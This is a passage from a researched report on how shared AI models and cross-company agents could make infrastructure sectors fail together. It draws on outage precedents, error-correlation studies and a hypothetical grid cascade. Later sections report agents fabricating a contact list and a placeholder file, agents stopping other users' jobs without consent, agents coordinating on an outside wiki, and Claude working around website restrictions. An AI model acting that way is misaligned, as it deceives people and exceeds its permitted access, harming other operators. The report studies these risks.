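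Operators that use different models can still share a host. On 23 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Anthropic models all began to return errors, in an incident that lasted 78 minutes according to the outage tracker IsAIDownNow (*Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). A company that kept a second Claude model as a backup might have gained nothing from it. Operators can also share a model without sharing a host, because Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models from their own data centres.

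For Thapa and colleagues, the AI supply chain also includes training data, software libraries and the document collections that models search. Any of these could give operators a common weakness that none of them knows about.

Nobody seems to have published a count of operators in different sectors that use the same model. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, argues that other sectors depend on foundation models built by a handful of companies. Its examples include fraud detection at banks and predictive maintenance on the grid, but both industries used machine learning for such work well before foundation models existed. The examples show that AI is widespread, but they don't show that a bank and a grid company run the same model.

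Operators can also share a model's mistakes without running the model, if it wrote some of their software. ARI cites a figure from GitHub that its Copilot coding assistant writes 46% of code on average. If programmers at two companies ask the same model for similar software, both companies' software could end up with the same bug.

### Precedents from shared software

Ordinary software has already caused joint failures through a shared product and a shared host.

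| Event | What the victims shared | Some of the sectors hit | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | A Ukrainian tax program, and a flaw in Windows | Shipping, banking, electricity, health, airports | About $10 billion in damage |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One security product for Windows | Airlines, health, banking, emergency calls | About 8.5 million computers |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | One region of a cloud host | Banking, payments, government, messaging | More than 17 million user reports |

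NotPetya was an attack, but it shows how many sectors a single shared product can affect. Hackers from Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The code hit banks, power companies, hospitals and airports in Ukraine, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It also spread through company networks on its own, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw. The shipping company Maersk, which had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa, had to rebuild 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, at a cost of up to $300 million. M.E.Doc was a shared cause of failure for the companies that used it, but most of Maersk's computers failed because the code spread to them from other computers.

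A routine software update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. The update made the company's security software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Because that software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the computers that received the update, and many could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and several American states had trouble with emergency calls. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, more than half of it in health care and banking.

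Even so, Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of Windows computers were affected, and no major power cut followed. The harm also varied between companies in the same industry. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner.

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began when two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Other Amazon services relied on it, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain and of Venmo, an American payment app, had trouble reaching their money. The British tax authority's website and the messaging app Signal also had problems. These organisations had little to do with each other, and some of their customers were thousands of miles from the fault.

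### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a run of outages in the United States led people to ask whether AI was now causing failures across sectors. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) listed nine outages in six days, and *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) collected the official explanations for several of them.

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
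|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and related services | A defect from July, which heavy traffic exposed |
| 13 November | The network behind US air traffic control | Two sites that flooded it with data, one during work on a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with payment delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 17 November | The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | A software patch |
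| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |

The air traffic failure disrupted 17 of the country's 22 control centres for long-distance flights and halted departures nationwide. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights afterwards, though not all because of the halt. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the affected servers were unresponsive at the worst point.

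VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the outages the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI in their Axios column, *Trust, but prepare*. They named four sources: updates to old equipment, hurried patches for flaws that AI had found, hackers who exploit existing weaknesses, and attacks by AI agents. They didn't list a shared model that stops or gives wrong answers. Anthropic had an outage on 13 November too, but Hochstein doesn't connect it to any of the others.

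The evidence that hurried patches were to blame is uneven. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed them for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches had played a part at both the banks and the NSA (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same, but that report relied on three unnamed people. Hochstein found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA's outage, and a Microsoft executive denied that AI tools had caused Microsoft's failure. Hanson notes that no federal agency has published an account examining the outages together.

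If patching caused the failures, AI was their shared cause, even though the organisations may not have used the same model. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Companies in every sector then had far more patches to install in the same few weeks, with less time to test each one. Different patches would break different systems on different days, so failures would cluster over weeks rather than strike everyone at once. That would raise $N$, the number of failures that begin each year, and make two of them more likely to overlap.

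### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Estimating how often two copies of a model will give wrong answers together requires a different kind of evidence, because they have to face similar questions before they can make the same mistake. Researchers have studied shared errors in ordinary software since the 1980s. They hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, the programs would rarely fail together, and a majority vote would hide most errors.

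John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without contact with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The students shared no code, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

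Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, where independence predicted 115. (The excess isn't directly comparable with the 1986 figure, because the expected number depends on how often each program fails.)

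Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two correct programs will always outvote a faulty one. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed.

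### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of errors in language models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

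| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. More accurate models did too, even when their makers and architectures differed. Buying from separate vendors may therefore give less protection as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI-written software, suggests that different vendors' models share errors because vendors train on much of the same public text, sometimes derive their models from a common base, and test them on the same benchmarks. It concludes that a different vendor's name is weak evidence of independence.

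Newer studies measure how often whole groups fail. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models label the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. If $\varphi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the number of independent judges to which $k$ models are equivalent is about

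$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

With nine models and a $\varphi$ of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above $1/\varphi$, or about 2.6.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is a small number of problems, and an error in the answer key would also mark every model wrong. In a separate comparison of 15 models, correlations were large even between families of models, and sharing a family added little. The average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on mixed questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

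Much of the overlap in failures arises because some questions are harder than others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Differences in difficulty alone predicted that the copies would fail together between 3.8 and 11.2 times as often as independent ones. Similarly, an unprecedented heatwave could mislead every demand forecast in the same way, whichever models the operators used. The effect of sharing a model is only the overlap beyond what operators with different models would have.

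### Monoculture in hiring and finance

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. In their model, two companies hire from one pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate recruiter. Each company may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, they can end up with worse employees than if both had used recruiters. The company that hires second then takes the next name on the same flawed list, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the applicants independently. Infrastructure operators could likewise create a shared risk without intending to if each sensibly buys the most accurate model.

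Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real résumés and 20 language models. Each company interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but with randomly assigned models the figure was around 20%. Random choice is a harsh comparison, though, because accurate recruiters would also agree about which applicants are unsuitable. In a second simulation, companies found good applicants least often when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each provider. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

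Financial regulators worry about the same pattern among banks and investors. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. It also warned that firms with similar models might take similar market positions and react alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, listed correlated behaviour and dependence on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns in November 2024.

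In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, and foundation models accounted for 17% of the uses. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the equivalent share for cloud providers was 73%.

These warnings describe what could happen, and neither body has reported a crisis caused by a shared AI model. They also concern a single sector. Banks are unusually exposed to shared wrong answers because thousands of firms face the same question at the same moment, such as whether to sell a falling bond. A flaw that misled all of them would still count as one sector's failure in $Np + C$, although a banking crisis could then spread to other sectors through prices and credit.

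### Whether separate deployments would fail differently

A good objection to these findings is that a bank and a grid company would use a shared model differently. They would give it different data, instructions, tools and permissions, so a flaw that matters at one might never appear at the other.

Microsoft's outage in November gives the reply some support. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was in Windows but affected only a configuration used by the company's own email service, not standard installations. Delta's slow recovery from the CrowdStrike failure also shows that the same fault can do very different amounts of damage.

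For AI models, researchers have mostly tested how changing the instructions affects shared failures, and the effect is small. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They scored how much two programs' failures overlapped, with zero meaning no more overlap than expected by chance. The average score was 2.04. Changing the prompt style lowered it by 0.03, and changing the model lowered it by 0.36. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, the average rose to 3.39. This is worrying for infrastructure, where serious failures often begin in unusual conditions.

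Nogueira and colleagues also compared the actual benefit of majority voting with the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of that hypothetical benefit overall, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs in a group.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically removed about 2% of the error, whereas averaging independent and unbiased answers would have removed 74% to 79%. Some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs, but differences between runs explained at most 11% of the variation in their errors.

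Both experiments compared answers to the same task. Two operators would differ much more, because they would give the model different tasks, documents and tools. Access to documents may matter a great deal. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all 34 models got one medical question wrong when they had to answer from memory, and it classed 33 of the errors as high-risk. A hospital might have avoided the error by giving its model the right reference, though an out-of-date reference might not have helped. None of these experiments gives one model to two different kinds of operator and counts the failures they share, which is the measurement needed to estimate how likely sectors are to fail together.

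### What the findings imply for β

Some researchers have applied the beta-factor model to AI. In this model, $\beta$ is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through an example in which two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults and $\beta$ is about 0.46, so nearly half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats $\beta$ as unknown and tries different values. The numbers in these papers don't come from infrastructure operators, and neither do those in the error studies.

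The agreement rates aren't enough to calculate $\beta$ either, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and $\beta$ is about zero. If they always fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 10% and $\beta$ is one. The published agreement rate would be 60% in either case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions.

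A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and asks how often both give the same wrong answer. In the example above, it would be about 3% for the unrelated errors and 60% for the identical ones. Chen's figure for problems that defeat every model is also more useful than an agreement rate. (Chen calls that figure $\beta$, but it is a share of all questions, whereas the beta factor is a share of failures.)

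Even a perfect measure of shared errors would describe questions, and most wrong answers never cause a power cut. Let $a$ be the share of an operator's serious failures that its AI model causes, $q$ the chance that the same error also occurs at the other operators in the same period, and $h$ the chance that it then gets past their safeguards. The model's contribution to $\beta$ is

$$\beta_{\text{AI}} = a \, q \, h.$$

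The shared model's contribution to $\beta$ can't be larger than $a$. If AI caused 10% of serious failures, the shared model would contribute at most 0.1, even if every copy made every mistake together. With invented values of 20% for $q$ and 50% for $h$, it would contribute 0.01. In the earlier five-sector example, a $\beta$ of that size made a joint failure of all five a million times more likely, but the example assumed that a shared event always hits every sector. That assumption doesn't always hold, since the CrowdStrike update reached many industries but didn't cut off the power.

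Because $\beta$ is a share, it can rise while joint failures become rarer. If better models caused a tenth as many failures, but each was twice as likely to strike everyone, joint failures would fall by four-fifths. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models have more similar errors is therefore compatible with safety improving overall.

The value of $q$ depends heavily on what the operators share. When a cloud host stops, every customer that depends on the failed service loses it at once, so $q$ is close to one, and the damage depends on each operator's fallback. A bad update can push $q$ nearly as high if the vendor sends it to everybody on the same day. For wrong answers, $q$ is probably much lower between sectors, because a bank's fraud screen and a water company's maintenance assistant are rarely asked the same question. The precedents fit this pattern, since they involved stopped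 services, a faulty update and a security flaw. However, operators have not relied on foundation models for long enough to rule out a joint failure from wrong answers. Such a failure would be most likely where two sectors depend on the same forecast, as electricity and water companies do during a heatwave.

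## How an AI agent could carry an error from one sector to another

An AI agent, unlike a shared model, could take an error from one operator and act on it at another. This would raise $p$, the share of failures that spread, in the expression $Np + C$. The error would have to leave the first operator in a form that the second operator's software accepts, and the second operator would have to act on it before anyone noticed.

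*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, is the most detailed study of agents that work across organisations. It groups deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no common rules. A company can inspect and switch off its own agents but not a supplier's.

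Reid and colleagues also interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about current practice. As of mid-2026, companies rarely connected their agents on purpose, and most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs. Some agents were already working in infrastructure. Telstra, an Australian telephone company, had tested agents that repair outages by moving network applications to healthy hardware. Freight companies, including DHL, used agents to negotiate rates with hauliers, but the hauliers were still mostly represented by people. Each of these examples stays within one sector, so premise 3 is still mainly a forecast for agents.

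### One agent with accounts at two operators

Suppose a maintenance contractor's agent can log in to the systems of both a water company and a grid company. Someone marks the wrong pumping station as closed for repairs in the water company's records. The agent reads the record and books maintenance on the power line to that station. The grid company then disconnects the line, and working pumps stop.

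An agent can carry an error this way only if it has an account at each operator and permission to change something at the second. It must also use information from one job in the other, and the error spreads only if nobody at the grid company has checked the booking with the water company. The damage the agent could do inside either company depends on how that company divides its network.

Such mix-ups are more likely because developers train language models mainly to deal with one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of whose information is whose. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information in about 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions not to. The tests didn't cover wrong settings, but an agent that confuses what two clients may know could also confuse which client's safety limits apply.

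An agent that lacks permission for an action can also get it done by asking an agent that has permission. Security engineers call this failure a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 that it wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. An accidental error in the same tool could spread the same way.

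The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out an agent that can disconnect a power line, for example, so operators who followed the advice would remove most of the risk of an agent carrying an error from one sector to another.

### Messages between agents of different organisations

An error can pass from one company's agent to another's in a message, even if neither has access to the other's systems. The receiving agent only has to accept the message as correct and have the authority to act on it.

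Even a correct message can mislead. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may use the same form but mean different things by a word such as "deadline" or "authorised". A grid company's agent might report that a line is "available" from two o'clock, meaning available for repair work, and a railway's agent might then schedule trains that draw power from it. Neither agent would record an error, because each would have acted correctly on its own understanding of the word.

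Fixed forms help when information is missing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for flights to Sydney. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty box for the departure airport would have made the agent stop and ask. But a form doesn't show whether a completed entry is correct.

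Later agents don't seem to correct many earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of three agents, in which the first planned a task, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Those agents belonged to one system, and agents from different companies might do worse because nobody has tested them together, or better if their owners have set them to distrust other companies' agents.

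The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how such a chain could break down. A small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until they strain the computers they run on. Parts of the system fail, the agents make up results to fill the gaps, and other agents accept those results as true. This scenario is also hypothetical, and the failure stays inside one organisation's system. If the failure did reach another company, the first company couldn't simply reverse its effects. Cancelling an order that a supplier has accepted requires the supplier's cooperation or a contract dispute, and people have to handle both, which is slower than agents acting on their own.

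### Shared data, memory and tools

Agents can pass on an error without sending each other anything. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. Four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't stop the mistake from spreading.

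For an error to pass between sectors this way, one operator's agent would have to write it to a store of information that another operator's agent relies on, such as a city's shared record of road closures. The second agent would also have to accept the entry without knowing its source. A label showing who made each entry, and on what evidence, would have distinguished the empty file from a real contact list.

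Agents may also share a registry, which lists the tools (programs) they can call. The agencies warn that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and tend to prefer tools with persuasive descriptions. A faulty tool that misled both a hospital's agent and a water company's agent would be a shared cause, unless one operator's own failure had introduced the fault.

### Many agents that follow one signal

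Agents at hundreds of companies might respond to the same electricity price or weather warning. Each response could be sensible by itself, but the combined effect could be dangerous if the agents get the signal at about the same time, respond in similar ways, and together control enough equipment to change the conditions the signal described.

For example, suppose 100 data centres can each move 20 megawatts of work into a particular hour, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. The average extra load is 1,000 megawatts. If they decide independently, its standard deviation is

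$$20\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 100 \text{ megawatts},$$

which a grid company can plan for. If one signal decides for all of them, the extra load is either zero or 2,000 megawatts. The average is still 1,000 megawatts, but the standard deviation is ten times larger.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small experiment. Each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The agents' instructions contained no number in some groups, the same number for all nine agents in others, and a different number for each agent in the rest.

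| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Giving the agents in a group different numbers instead of the same one barely changed how often they picked option A overall (158 times out of 216 for Sol, compared with 160), but it spread the choices better within each group. With different numbers, 9 of the 24 Sol groups completed all eight jobs, compared with none with the same number. This remedy depends on the model, because a third model, Haiku, picked A whatever its instructions contained.

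Reactions can also trigger further reactions. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to an energy company when it cuts its price slightly. The company raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next company, which does the same. A real precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading software, which didn't use language models, helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the Australian study, acknowledges in its summary that none of these failures is entirely new. It argues that agents make them faster and larger, and leave people fewer chances to step in.

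### Protective responses that add to the disturbance

In both the 2003 North American blackout and the 2025 Iberian one, equipment that disconnected automatically to prevent damage made the blackout worse. AI agents could add automatic responses of this kind. These responses would make a failure worse only if they took away something another system needs and many agents responded at once, before their operators could coordinate.

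Ordinary safety advice could create these conditions. The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person, which makes sense for one agent. But if a telephone outage cut off the data that 300 delivery agents rely on, all 300 might stop together. Ten staff who each need three minutes per case would take an hour and a half to clear the queue, delaying deliveries. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for reviewers, and slowing or pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it.

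In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) propose that agents under stress switch to simpler, more cautious rules instead of stopping. For example, a fuel delivery agent could repeat the previous day's schedule, which would be inefficient but would keep fuel moving.

### A hypothetical case: the wrong demand forecast

The following case is hypothetical. The numbers and times are invented, as are the assumptions about how quickly people respond and how protective equipment behaves.

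At noon, a grid company publishes its forecast of electricity demand for six in the evening. Because of a faulty data feed, it forecasts 9,400 megawatts instead of the correct 10,000. The company schedules 9,400 megawatts of generation and keeps another 800 in reserve. The reserve could cover the 600-megawatt error, so the error alone would not cause anyone to lose power.

However, agents at other companies read the forecast too. None of them has an account at the grid company.

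| Time | What the agent or equipment detects | What it does | What would stop it | How long a person has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Warehouse agents see cheap power forecast for 18:00 | Delay the cooling of cold stores until then, adding 200 megawatts | A limit on how much cooling can move to one hour | Almost six hours |
| 12:10 | Data-centre agents see the same low price | Move computing jobs to 18:00, adding 300 megawatts | A duty to send their plans to the grid company, which could then correct its own | Almost six hours |
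| 12:30 | A fuel-delivery agent sees plenty of spare power and expects no power cuts | Postpones a delivery to a telephone exchange, whose backup generator has two hours of fuel left | A minimum fuel level that the agent can't change | Three and a half hours, until the last lorry leaves |
| 18:00 | Load-shedding equipment detects a shortage | Cuts off 300 megawatts of customers, including the exchange and the fuel depot | Extra generation, or a call asking the data centres to pause | Ten minutes after the control room sees the reserve running out |
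| 18:00 | Protective equipment at the data centres detects a dip in voltage | Moves 400 megawatts of load to their own generators | Settings that tolerate a short dip | None |
| 18:30 | Data-centre agents see that the voltage is normal | Reconnect the 400 megawatts all at once | An agreement to reconnect in stages | Fifteen minutes after the control room restores the first customers |
| 20:15 | The exchange's generator runs out of fuel | Stops, and the telephones fail | A delivery from a depot that has power | An hour and three quarters |

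If $e$ is the forecast error, $s$ the load that the agents shift and $r$ the reserve, the shortage at six o'clock is

$$e + s - r = 600 + 500 - 800 = 300 \text{ megawatts}.$$

The agents have turned a harmless error into a power cut. If they had spread the 500 megawatts evenly over six hours, they would have added only about 83 megawatts at six o'clock, and the reserve would have been enough.

The data centres' protective response helps at first, because their switch to their own generators leaves the grid with 400 megawatts to spare. At 18:15 the control room uses 300 of those to restore the customers it had cut off. When the data centres all return to the grid at 18:30, it is 300 megawatts short again, and the same customers lose power for the rest of the evening.

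The telephones fail only because the power cut and the postponed delivery coincide. With a full tank, the exchange would have kept running until demand fell. The depot can't send an emergency delivery because its pumps have no power.

Signs of trouble are fewest in the afternoon, when people have the most time to intervene. A warehouse manager who looked at the agent's plan then would see a lower electricity bill. The grid company has the best chance of catching the error, because someone there might ask why the forecast is 6% below yesterday's demand when the weather is the same.

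Extra checks at the other companies would help little if those checks relied on the same forecast. The data centres and the fuel company might check only that their plans fit the published figure, and so miss any error in it.

Real grids have defences that this hypothetical case leaves out. Grid companies update their forecasts during the day and can often buy power from neighbouring grids. A large grid can also absorb much bigger shocks. The trade publication Machine reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) that an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected 4,200 megawatts of generation, yet the wider supply remained stable. The hypothetical case is therefore more plausible on a small or isolated grid that is already short of spare capacity.

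Much of this could also happen without AI agents, because simple software that looks for cheap power would shift the same load. But ordinary software would change the fuel delivery only if someone had decided that a demand forecast should affect diesel deliveries and written a program to connect them. An agent could make that connection itself after finding the forecast on a public website. The grid company wouldn't know that fuel deliveries now depended on its forecast, so it wouldn't think to warn the fuel company about a mistake.

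### Whether other agents would catch the error

Adding agents may not add checks, even though each one could notice another's mistake. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

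No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating only 27 of those at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

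Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. They explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

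Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. This would be hard to copy between sectors, because nobody has the authority to change both a grid company's forecast and a fuel company's schedule. The teams in the experiment also had a common manager and goal, which agents at separate operators would lack.

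In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came closer to that situation by giving each user a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in which users competed for a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group order or booking, or a place in a queue of software changes. They compared the separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In the computing scenarios, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send each other messages and 7% when they couldn't. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

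Sending a message didn't ensure that the other agent used it. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, and in at least 94% of completed runs someone had sent it to the agent that finalised the order. But that agent had the message in its working context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then stopped agents from finalising an order until they had read all their messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of those they reran without any change.

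Agents sometimes failed to act even when they had the facts. Opus 5 teams at the clinic missed some urgent patients whose details had arrived over several calls, and in 57% of those misses the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts. In the hypothetical power cut, the fuel-delivery agent could similarly receive a warning from the grid company and still not change its schedule.

In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents also harmed other users directly, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Groups usually got more valuable work done in the runs where it happened. If one company's agent cut off another company's service to improve the overall result, the second company would find that harder to accept.

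The coordinator usually performed best in these experiments, but as a single agent with access to every operator's affairs, it also gives an error the shortest route from one operator to another. Separate agents provide fewer such routes but coordinate less well. Neither experiment planted an error at one organisation to see whether it reached another, and neither involved infrastructure. The experiments therefore show how agents neglect problems, but do not measure how often a failure would cross between sectors.

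### Agents that acted on outside organisations' systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents acted on other organisations' systems in ways the companies hadn't intended. Machine reports that OpenAI agents given web-research tasks exchanged answers by posting on a German wiki. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on outside websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

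The agents in these incidents crossed organisational boundaries, but neither account describes a cascade between sectors, in which a failure at one infrastructure operator causes a failure at another. The incidents do weaken the assumption that an error can travel only along connections that somebody has set up. The agents on the wiki created their own shared store of information, though nobody had given them an account for the purpose.

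Public records would probably miss a small cascade if one had occurred. Reid and colleagues note that data on real agent failures are scarce, both because the main incident databases record harm only once it is public and because companies have reputations to protect. If an agent misread a supplier's message and delayed a few deliveries, the two companies might correct the mistake without telling anyone, or without realising that an agent had caused it.

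## How industrial security standards divide a control system

Premise 4 is that AI opens paths that existing barriers do not block, so it depends on what those barriers are. Engineers usually use two schemes to help decide where to put them. The Purdue model sorts a company's equipment into levels, and the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), group it into zones.

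### The Purdue model

Researchers at Purdue University developed the Purdue model in the early 1990s. The version below combines descriptions from SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | What it contains | At a water company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Services for the whole company | Email and corporate accounts |
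| 4 | Business computers at one site | Customer billing |
| 3.5 | A buffer network | A copy of the flow records |
| 3 | Operations support for a site or region | The pumping schedule |
| 2 | Supervision of the process, including SCADA | The operators' screens |
| 1 | Controllers | The device that runs a pump |
| 0 | Sensors and machinery | A level sensor, a pump motor |

Other versions assign the levels differently. Tripwire's *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)* points out that the original 1990 publication put the operator's console at level 1, while some recent diagrams put it at level 3.

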